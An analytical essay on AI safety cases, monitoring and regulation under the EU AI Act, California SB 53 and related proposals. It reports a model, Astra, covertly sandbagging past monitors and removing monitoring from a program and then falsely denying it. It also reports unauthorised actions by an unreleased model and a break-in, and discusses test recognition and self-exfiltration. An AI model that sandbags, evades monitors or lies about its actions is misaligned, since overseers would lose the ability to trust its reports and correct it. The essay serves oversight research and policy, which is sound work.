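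The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could use probabilities instead. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent. It can then be 81% sure that all four are true. If it learns that its monitors miss most sandbagging and its confidence in claim 4 drops to 60%, its confidence in all four falls to 51%. These figures are minimums for its confidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model may lack it even if one of the claims is false. Longer arguments start with lower confidence, such as 60% for ten independent claims at 95% each.

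### Arguing from safeguards

A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks an ability can assume that the model has it and argue that safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it extended the strict security it required for Astra to all other cybersecurity-related work. For that work, the safeguards no longer depended on an estimate of the model's ability.

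This argument requires the developer to measure how often the safeguards stop someone who is trying hard to get past them. It matters little if the model reaches the top score on a capability test, because the developer has already conceded that the model has the capability. Weak elicitation is still a problem, because an attack team that gives up too early makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

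Whether sandbagging undermines the argument depends on who the attacker is. People can test the safeguards against human misuse without relying on the model to try its best. Containment safeguards, however, have to hold against the model itself. If the models that OpenAI uses to attack its own containment held back, the containment would look sound even if it wasn't.

Past failures are useful evidence because the developer already knows what the model did. Before OpenAI restored internal use of an unreleased model that had taken unauthorised actions, it replayed a small set of those cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

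Repairs to safeguards need their own evidence, so OpenAI's patches for the flaws that METR and Redwood found shouldn't count for much in a safety case until somebody retries the exploits.

### Arguing from alignment or limited access

The developer can instead argue that the model would behave well even if it could do the harm. To support this argument, the developer has to know what the model does when it has an opportunity to cause harm and thinks nobody will notice. Barnett and Thiergart believe that no method exists for measuring this, even in theory. Developers can test a model in situations where it seems able to misbehave undetected. These tests can catch a model that misbehaves, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a sophisticated model might recognise that it is being tested.

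A saturated hacking test doesn't affect the argument that a model is aligned, but possible sandbagging does, because a model that recognises capability tests can probably recognise behavioural tests too. A developer that argues its model is too well aligned to sandbag is also assuming part of what it needs to prove. Alignment is therefore a poor replacement for an inability argument that failed because of sandbagging, although OpenAI relied heavily on alignment when it released Astra.

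An argument from limited access depends on who can use the model. The developer has to check its customers' identities, watch for shared accounts, and measure how well it protects the model from theft. None of this requires a capability score, so the argument can still hold after all three losses when the danger is human misuse. But if somebody steals the model, the restrictions on customers no longer protect against misuse. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already steal frontier models. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't use the argument at all.

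Limiting outside access also does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own, because the developer's staff still use it. A model good at hacking might get around the security and copy itself to an unmonitored server. To judge that risk, the developer would need to know how good the model is at hacking, which it can no longer measure.

Arguments back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the safeguards argument and the alignment argument each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test, that chance rises to about 5%. A developer that replaces a failed argument should therefore find out what caused the failure and check whether the same cause could affect the replacement.

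### Reopening a case when a reading changes

A safety case can also become outdated without anybody noticing, as attackers learn new methods, outside programmers build better tools, or the developer updates the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore attach two protocols to their template. One describes how to revise the case when circumstances change, and the other describes how to take the model offline quickly if there is evidence that the case is failing.

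They also suggest that developers join schemes for sharing information about new attacks and follow public leaderboards to see how much new tools improve similar models. Another suggestion is to check whether abilities have grown smoothly as models got bigger, because a model could probably resist retraining only after a sudden jump in ability. A developer could go further and attach a measurement and a limit to every claim, as in this illustration.

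| Claim | Reading to watch | Reopen the case when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable model would pass | Real attacks that used the model | A non-expert succeeds with its help |
| 2. This model scored below the pass mark | Score after each update | The score comes within 10 points of the pass mark |
| 3. The testers drew out the ability | Best outside score for a similar model | It exceeds the developer's own result by 10 points |
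| 4. The model did not hold back | Share of instructed sandbagging that monitors catch | The share falls below 90% |

Under the last row, Astra would have reopened every case that relied on claim 4, because OpenAI's monitors missed most of its covert sandbagging.

Reopening a case must have consequences, or the developer can leave it open indefinitely. While the case is open, the developer should treat the affected claim as missing and classify the model without it. It could also suspend permission to run the model in research. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw approval of a job's safety case when a reading falls outside its limit, and Control Room could then cut off the job's access to the model.

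Goemans and colleagues identify two weaknesses in relying on monitoring after release. Harm may come faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. An automatic rule helps more with the second problem than the first. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that Control Room's 35-second limit applies only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent results on the system's performance and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

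### Safety cases before training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The initial guidelines focus on alignment, containment and monitoring, so the case for a training run wouldn't rest mainly on the model being too weak to do harm.

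The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the measures. People and AI agents would review the training data, and graders would penalise the model for trying to exploit its environment. The automated graders wouldn't see the model's chain of thought, which should avoid teaching the model to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Copies of the model saved during training would test the sandboxes and any service the model could reach, including a stored copy of the internet, by attacking them. A monitor with a high detection rate would alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

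Two of the guidelines address the loss of measurement more directly. Under the first, developers would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, much like the limits in the table above. Under the second, they would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so an agent that hid its work could not erase the record afterwards. The transcripts would still lack anything the agent had never written down.

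Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the guidelines would also have staff write dissents before a run, explaining how it might go wrong, and would require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This seems right, since the argument that a model is safe because it is aligned fails once the model makes the attempt.

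thezvi thinks the full plan would be a large improvement, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It also covers only reinforcement learning, and leaves out use inside and outside the company.

By November OpenAI had made safety cases compulsory for much of its research. Raj reported Control Room's requirement on 12 November, and OpenAI says in its account of 18 November that it has introduced safety cases. In late September they were still an aspiration. OpenAI may have moved very fast, but since it requires a case for so many routine jobs, it probably also accepts something much lighter than an aviation safety case.

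The November account also describes how the argument changes as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Once staff use the model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. Evidence of alignment is also the evidence most weakened when a model recognises tests. The review between stages therefore has to examine a largely new argument, and a clean record in a sealed environment is weak evidence of what the model would do with access to the company's systems.

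### What safety engineers object to

Safety cases began formally in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare work on safety cases for frontier AI with that tradition and find that it uses too few of the tradition's methods. If they are right, the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation gives little reason to trust them in AI.

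Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases instead justify a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they didn't crash in testing. They want a safety case to cover choices about training data and architecture, the tests before release, and what the developer does afterwards.

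Feakins and colleagues also object that no argument in the template connects its evidence to its claim. Goemans and colleagues claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and support this with evidence of monitoring and response plans. The missing argument would have to show that the developer can notice an attack, decide what to do and shut off the model before the harm becomes unacceptable. To write it, the developer would have to estimate how long each step takes, which is the first weakness that Goemans and colleagues identified.

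A safety case can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development.

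Their approach would make a case less fragile. If a developer had removed dangerous biological material from the training data, the removal would still be some evidence of safety after the biology test failed, and the model couldn't fake it. But the approach helps less with hacking, because hacking overlaps heavily with the programming that developers want their models to learn. It is also much harder to predict how a training choice will affect a model's abilities than how a thicker blade will affect an engine. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI.

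Some of their own evidence also depends on tests that a model could distort. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% as an example of reducing a risk. Those rates come from behavioural tests, so a model that recognised the tests could make the improvement look larger than it was.

Their warning against splitting a safety case into separate pieces for separate stages is more persuasive. OpenAI's reviews between stages could have this problem. If staff discover during internal use that a model can deceive monitors, the discovery also affects claims the company approved during research. A single case for the model's whole life would make those claims easier to trace.

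### Writing a new argument after the old one fails

Skeptics can object that none of this restrains a developer very much, because a company whose argument fails can always write another. thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic's current policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. As he reads it, the policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. He calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

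When a model becomes too capable for an inability argument, the developer is supposed to switch to one based on safeguards, so a new argument isn't suspicious in itself. But if the developer keeps submitting arguments until one is accepted, reviewers are more likely to accept a bad one. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept a bad argument 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that submits five bad arguments in turn has a 41% chance of getting one accepted. To keep the overall chance at 10%, reviewers would have to wrongly accept each one only about 2% of the time. Choosing tests can create the same problem, since evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on.

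Reviewers should therefore see every argument that the developer has abandoned, along with the reason. Safety engineers already keep hazard logs, which list each danger and what the company has done about it. An entry for Astra's ability to sandbag undetected would stay open until OpenAI had evidence that it had fixed the problem, so a later safety case could not leave it out. Feakins and colleagues describe how a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so a named person would have to take responsibility for any entry still open at release.

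The developer can also choose its fallback before testing begins. In Astra's case, OpenAI could have announced that if its monitors failed to catch instructed sandbagging, it would stop counting low biology scores as evidence and would have to show that its safeguards could handle a model with Critical abilities in biology. OpenAI could still have proposed a different argument later, but reviewers could have compared that argument with the one it had promised.

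## What the law requires, and what has been proposed

The law largely determines whether anyone can stop a developer that announces how it will respond to a failed test and then does something else. The European Union and California already regulate how developers manage severe risks from their most capable models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California's duty to report mostly begins once a model has done harm, while the EU expects a developer to act earlier, when its evidence of safety weakens.

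### Article 55 and the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties, summarised in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; track, report and address serious incidents; and keep the model secure. Only the duty about incidents depends on something having gone wrong, so a developer that can no longer evaluate its model could be in breach even if the model is behaving well.

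Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed by May 2026. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

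Under the code, a test must measure what it claims to measure, its results must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to reproduce them. Developers must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about, and use the best available methods to minimise sandbagging. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whether the testers are internal or external. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, though OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the code.

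These standards rule out relying on a test just because it still produces a score. However, "state of the art" is relative to what the field can do. If nobody can reliably detect sandbagging, a developer can use the best available method and still learn very little.

The code addresses this by requiring a safety margin. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability, and safeguards that someone might bypass or switch off. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines the risk is acceptable with that margin included. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

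Losing a test should widen the margin, and a wide enough margin makes the risk unacceptable, but the loss doesn't automatically trigger a restriction. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no method for choosing its size, even though the size can decide the result, as with Astra's biology scores.

The code also requires risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. This could be awkward for OpenAI, whose public framework has no cybersecurity tier above Critical. A developer in that position would have to define a higher tier, and could then also move a model there if it was already in the existing top tier.

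### When evidence weakens without an incident

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, much like the conditions for reopening a safety case. It should also describe changes that affect safeguards. The European Commission's example, a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read, matches Astra's reduced monitorability.

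The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples are a development that casts doubt on whether test results carry over to real use, a change in how people use the model, and a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't). A separate rule requires the developer to reassess its whole safety framework if a safeguard has become materially less effective.

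Losing a test or a monitor can therefore create a duty under the code, even without harm or proof that the model is dangerous. The deadlines are loose, however. The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days after approving it internally to give it to the AI Office, so a slow internal review delays the notice. The rule is stricter for deliberate changes, such as further training, because the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

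For its most capable models, a developer must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or the developer will surpass it within a month. This limits how long a problem could go unreported, but six months is longer than the time between some of OpenAI's flagship releases.

The code sets one fixed deadline for replacing evidence that has failed. A developer can skip some of the work on a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". If the older model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the skipped work. This is close to the time-limited default discussed earlier and has the same fault, because the newer model can stay in use for six months after the main evidence for its safety has failed.

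### Serious incidents and the Commission's powers

Incident reporting, by contrast, depends on harm. Under the Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system's failure directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) written for a different group of AI systems. The code sets these deadlines for an initial report on a general-purpose model.

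| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. But the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so if the developer's monitor has stopped working, the period may start late or never. The monitor's failure isn't itself a reportable incident.

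Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers without waiting for harm to occur. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

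These evaluations could involve more access than most outside tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request the model's weights, the ability to change the system while it runs, and any access that the company's employees have. With the weights, evaluators could retrain the model to check for hidden abilities. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for the company to learn the test and train the model for it.

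Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request mitigation if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may struggle to substantiate a concern if its own test is as uninformative as the developer's. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial grounds for finding that the developer broke the law. Those grounds might exist if the developer knew its test had failed and never reassessed the risk.

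### California's clause on deception

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
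2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

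A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

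Only the fourth clause can apply when no harm has occurred. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to cases that result in harm. The fourth clause still requires evidence that the model deceived the developer and that catastrophic risk has increased, so it doesn't cover a monitor failing because of a software fault or because the model writes less.

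The exception for tests covers OpenAI's finding that Astra could sandbag without detection, because OpenAI had told it to sandbag. The exception probably wouldn't cover a model that sandbagged unprompted on an ordinary biology test, because that test is designed to elicit biological knowledge rather than deception. The developer would then have to decide whether a capability test counts as one of its "controls", and I expect lawyers would disagree.

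The October case, in which Astra removed monitoring from a program and falsely denied it, fits the clause better, because it happened during real work and the false answer looks deceptive. But OpenAI could argue that Astra didn't use deception to subvert anything, since it gave the false answer after removing the monitoring. That argument seems weak, because a false denial can keep the monitoring from being restored. OpenAI could also argue that the episode didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is harder to judge from outside the company.

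The clause also has the incentive problem described earlier. A developer has to report deception it discovers, so a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report.

SB 53's other duties fill some of this gap. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it manages models that get around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. No developer, whatever its revenue, may make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, so a company that learned its monitor had got much worse couldn't keep advertising the old detection rate.

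These duties are hard to enforce. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which may not show whether a particular company reported one.

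### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the framework that California requires the company to have and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. California also requires OpenAI to follow it, so its wording matters more than it would in a voluntary policy.

OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It gives this precautionary classification as an example of what it has done and doesn't promise to do it every time. It commits more clearly to treating the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and to including appropriate safety margins.

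The document also covers models that evade monitors, for which the Preparedness Framework has no class. In it, OpenAI sets three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model might subtly underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is evading human control.

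Astra seems to meet part of the description of Tier 2. It evaded the chain-of-thought monitor when it was told to sandbag, but it almost never completed sabotage without being caught by a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. The effect of a Tier 2 rating is less clear, because OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and the public text doesn't assign particular safeguards to any of them. The EU code calls for a general description of the safeguards each tier requires, and OpenAI may have included one in the full version it gives the AI Office.

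OpenAI's public summary of its duty to update model reports is narrower than the duty in the code. It gives a change in capability, riskier use, and a serious incident as examples, but leaves out near misses and doubts about whether tests carry over to real use. It also says OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the code's condition also covers the model's tendencies and the tools it can use. The examples aren't exhaustive, so OpenAI may still update a report after losing a test. But an employee who followed only the summary could miss the duty most relevant to a loss of measurement.

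If a model's risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards. OpenAI monitors models already in use for signs that they need more safeguards, but it sets no condition for withdrawing a model.

### A monitor that gets worse

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. In early December 2026, its staff test the monitor on planted cases of covert misbehaviour and find that it catches 40% of them, down from 90%. Customers have started using the model for longer tasks, which the monitor assesses poorly. Nobody knows of any harm, and nothing suggests the model has deceived anyone.

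The monitor now misses 60% of misbehaviour, up from 10%. The developer's duties would be roughly as follows.

| Rules | Whom the developer must tell | By when | Whether it must restrict use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The AI Office, through an updated model report | Five business days after approving the update, which it must finish in a reasonable time | Yes, if it can't show that the risk is still acceptable with a safety margin |
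| California SB 53 | Nobody immediately; the Office of Emergency Services if the failure changes its assessment of risk from internal use | The next summary, normally within three months | Only if its own framework requires this |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody yet | The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor, if the failure bears on compliance | The yearly audits that start in 2028 | The audit duty alone doesn't require it |

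If the developer took two weeks to reassess the model and approved the update on Monday 14 December, the AI Office would receive it by 21 December. If the review took three months, it might hear nothing until March. It could object that three months was unreasonable, but only if it knew that the monitor had failed.

If OpenAI lost the ability to measure a model's capabilities, its response under its own framework would start with an internal investigation. Staff would decide whether the failure was a safety incident and how severe it was, and then check for legal duties to report it, though they would probably find none in California.

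Small changes to the facts would change which reports are required. If staff discovered that the model had been deliberately misleading the monitor while doing customers' work, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk, California would require a report within 15 days. The EU would not treat it as a serious incident unless it had led to harm. If the model had instead used the gap to copy its weights to an outside server, the EU code would require a report within five days, but California's clause on stolen weights wouldn't apply unless someone had been hurt.

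In all of these cases, the developer should restrict the model's riskiest uses, at least until it has repaired the monitor or shown that other safeguards are enough. In the original case, only the EU's rules come close to requiring such restrictions.

### Assessors inside the company

Regulators can't respond to a failure they don't know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators could check whether monitors cover the important work and catch harmful behaviour, and whether anyone follows up the alerts.

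Two trials in 2026 show what this can achieve. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised employee-like access.

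Evaluators also need someone to report problems to. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if the company's own arrangements have failed. Evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

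When a developer can no longer measure a model's capabilities, a route for escalating the problem to the government should probably exist from the start, because the board can overrule management but has the same commercial interest in keeping the model on sale. Evaluators may also need legal protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives no protection from retaliation to organisations that evaluate models, so a developer could end the contract of an evaluator that reported a failed monitor.

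Illinois takes a more limited approach. Under SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, large developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. An auditor might discover that a developer had quietly stopped validating its tests, but perhaps not until a year later.

### A duty to monitor

OpenAI wants national rules as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026). Lehane writes that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place".

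If the law required effective monitoring, a developer whose monitor's detection rate fell to 40% could be in breach without any harm or deception. But a legislature would have to define "effective", preferably with a minimum detection rate for each kind of misbehaviour. Otherwise, each company would set its own standard.

Lehane's notification proposal is narrower. It would require a developer to promptly tell an organisation if a model got past the organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the weeks when OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to prevent it.

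He also supports shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop, and would apply the rules only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws, including the RAISE Act and SB 315. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one to approve independent assessors and one to set standards for AI auditors. A common rule would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being cautious, though one can be cynical about a company asking for regulation.

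### Making escalation automatic

Neither an embedded assessor nor a duty to monitor would automatically raise a model's class. A legislature could make that automatic by borrowing from the emissions rules, which require operators with poor monitoring records to report higher values. Each developer would list the tests and monitors that a model's class depends on, the lowest detection rate it will accept for each, and the date of the next check. If a check failed or was overdue, the developer would have 15 days to tell the regulator. The developer would apply the safeguards of the next higher class, or tighter restrictions if the model was already in the top class, until a check succeeded.

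The main objection is that a badly designed check would be expensive, because it would often restrict models for no reason. To show a detection rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence, a developer could require its monitor to catch 13 out of 13 planted cases. But a monitor with a true detection rate of 90% would pass only about 25% of the time. With 100 planted cases and a pass mark of 87, the same monitor would pass about 88% of the time, and a pass would still show a rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence. Planting more cases costs money, though probably much less than wrongly restricting a flagship model.

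Embedded assessments take up the time of staff who could be doing other safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden. They also suggest having evaluators work continuously, which is more expensive than occasional visits but saves evaluators from relearning the company's systems each time.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because evaluators might see trade secrets and attackers could use a public notice that a monitor had failed to time an attack. Companies can vet evaluators, limit what they take off site, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. The notice can be confidential at first, as incident reports in California already are, but the developer shouldn't be able to hide the failure permanently. Under the proposal for embedded assessments, the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive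 information, and the evaluators would say if a redaction affected their conclusions.

Regulators may also lack the staff to do much with the notices. Christoph says the unit that oversees the most advanced models in the EU is small, and that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the computing threshold could soon include hundreds of models. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or use better criteria, and to pay enough to attract technical experts.

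An automatic rule would need fewer experts than the EU's current approach. Deciding whether a safety margin is appropriate takes detailed knowledge of the model, while almost anyone can see that a check is three weeks overdue. The regulator would still need experts to judge whether the planted cases were too easy. Evaluators already working inside the company could provide some of that help if they can report to the regulator without the company's permission.
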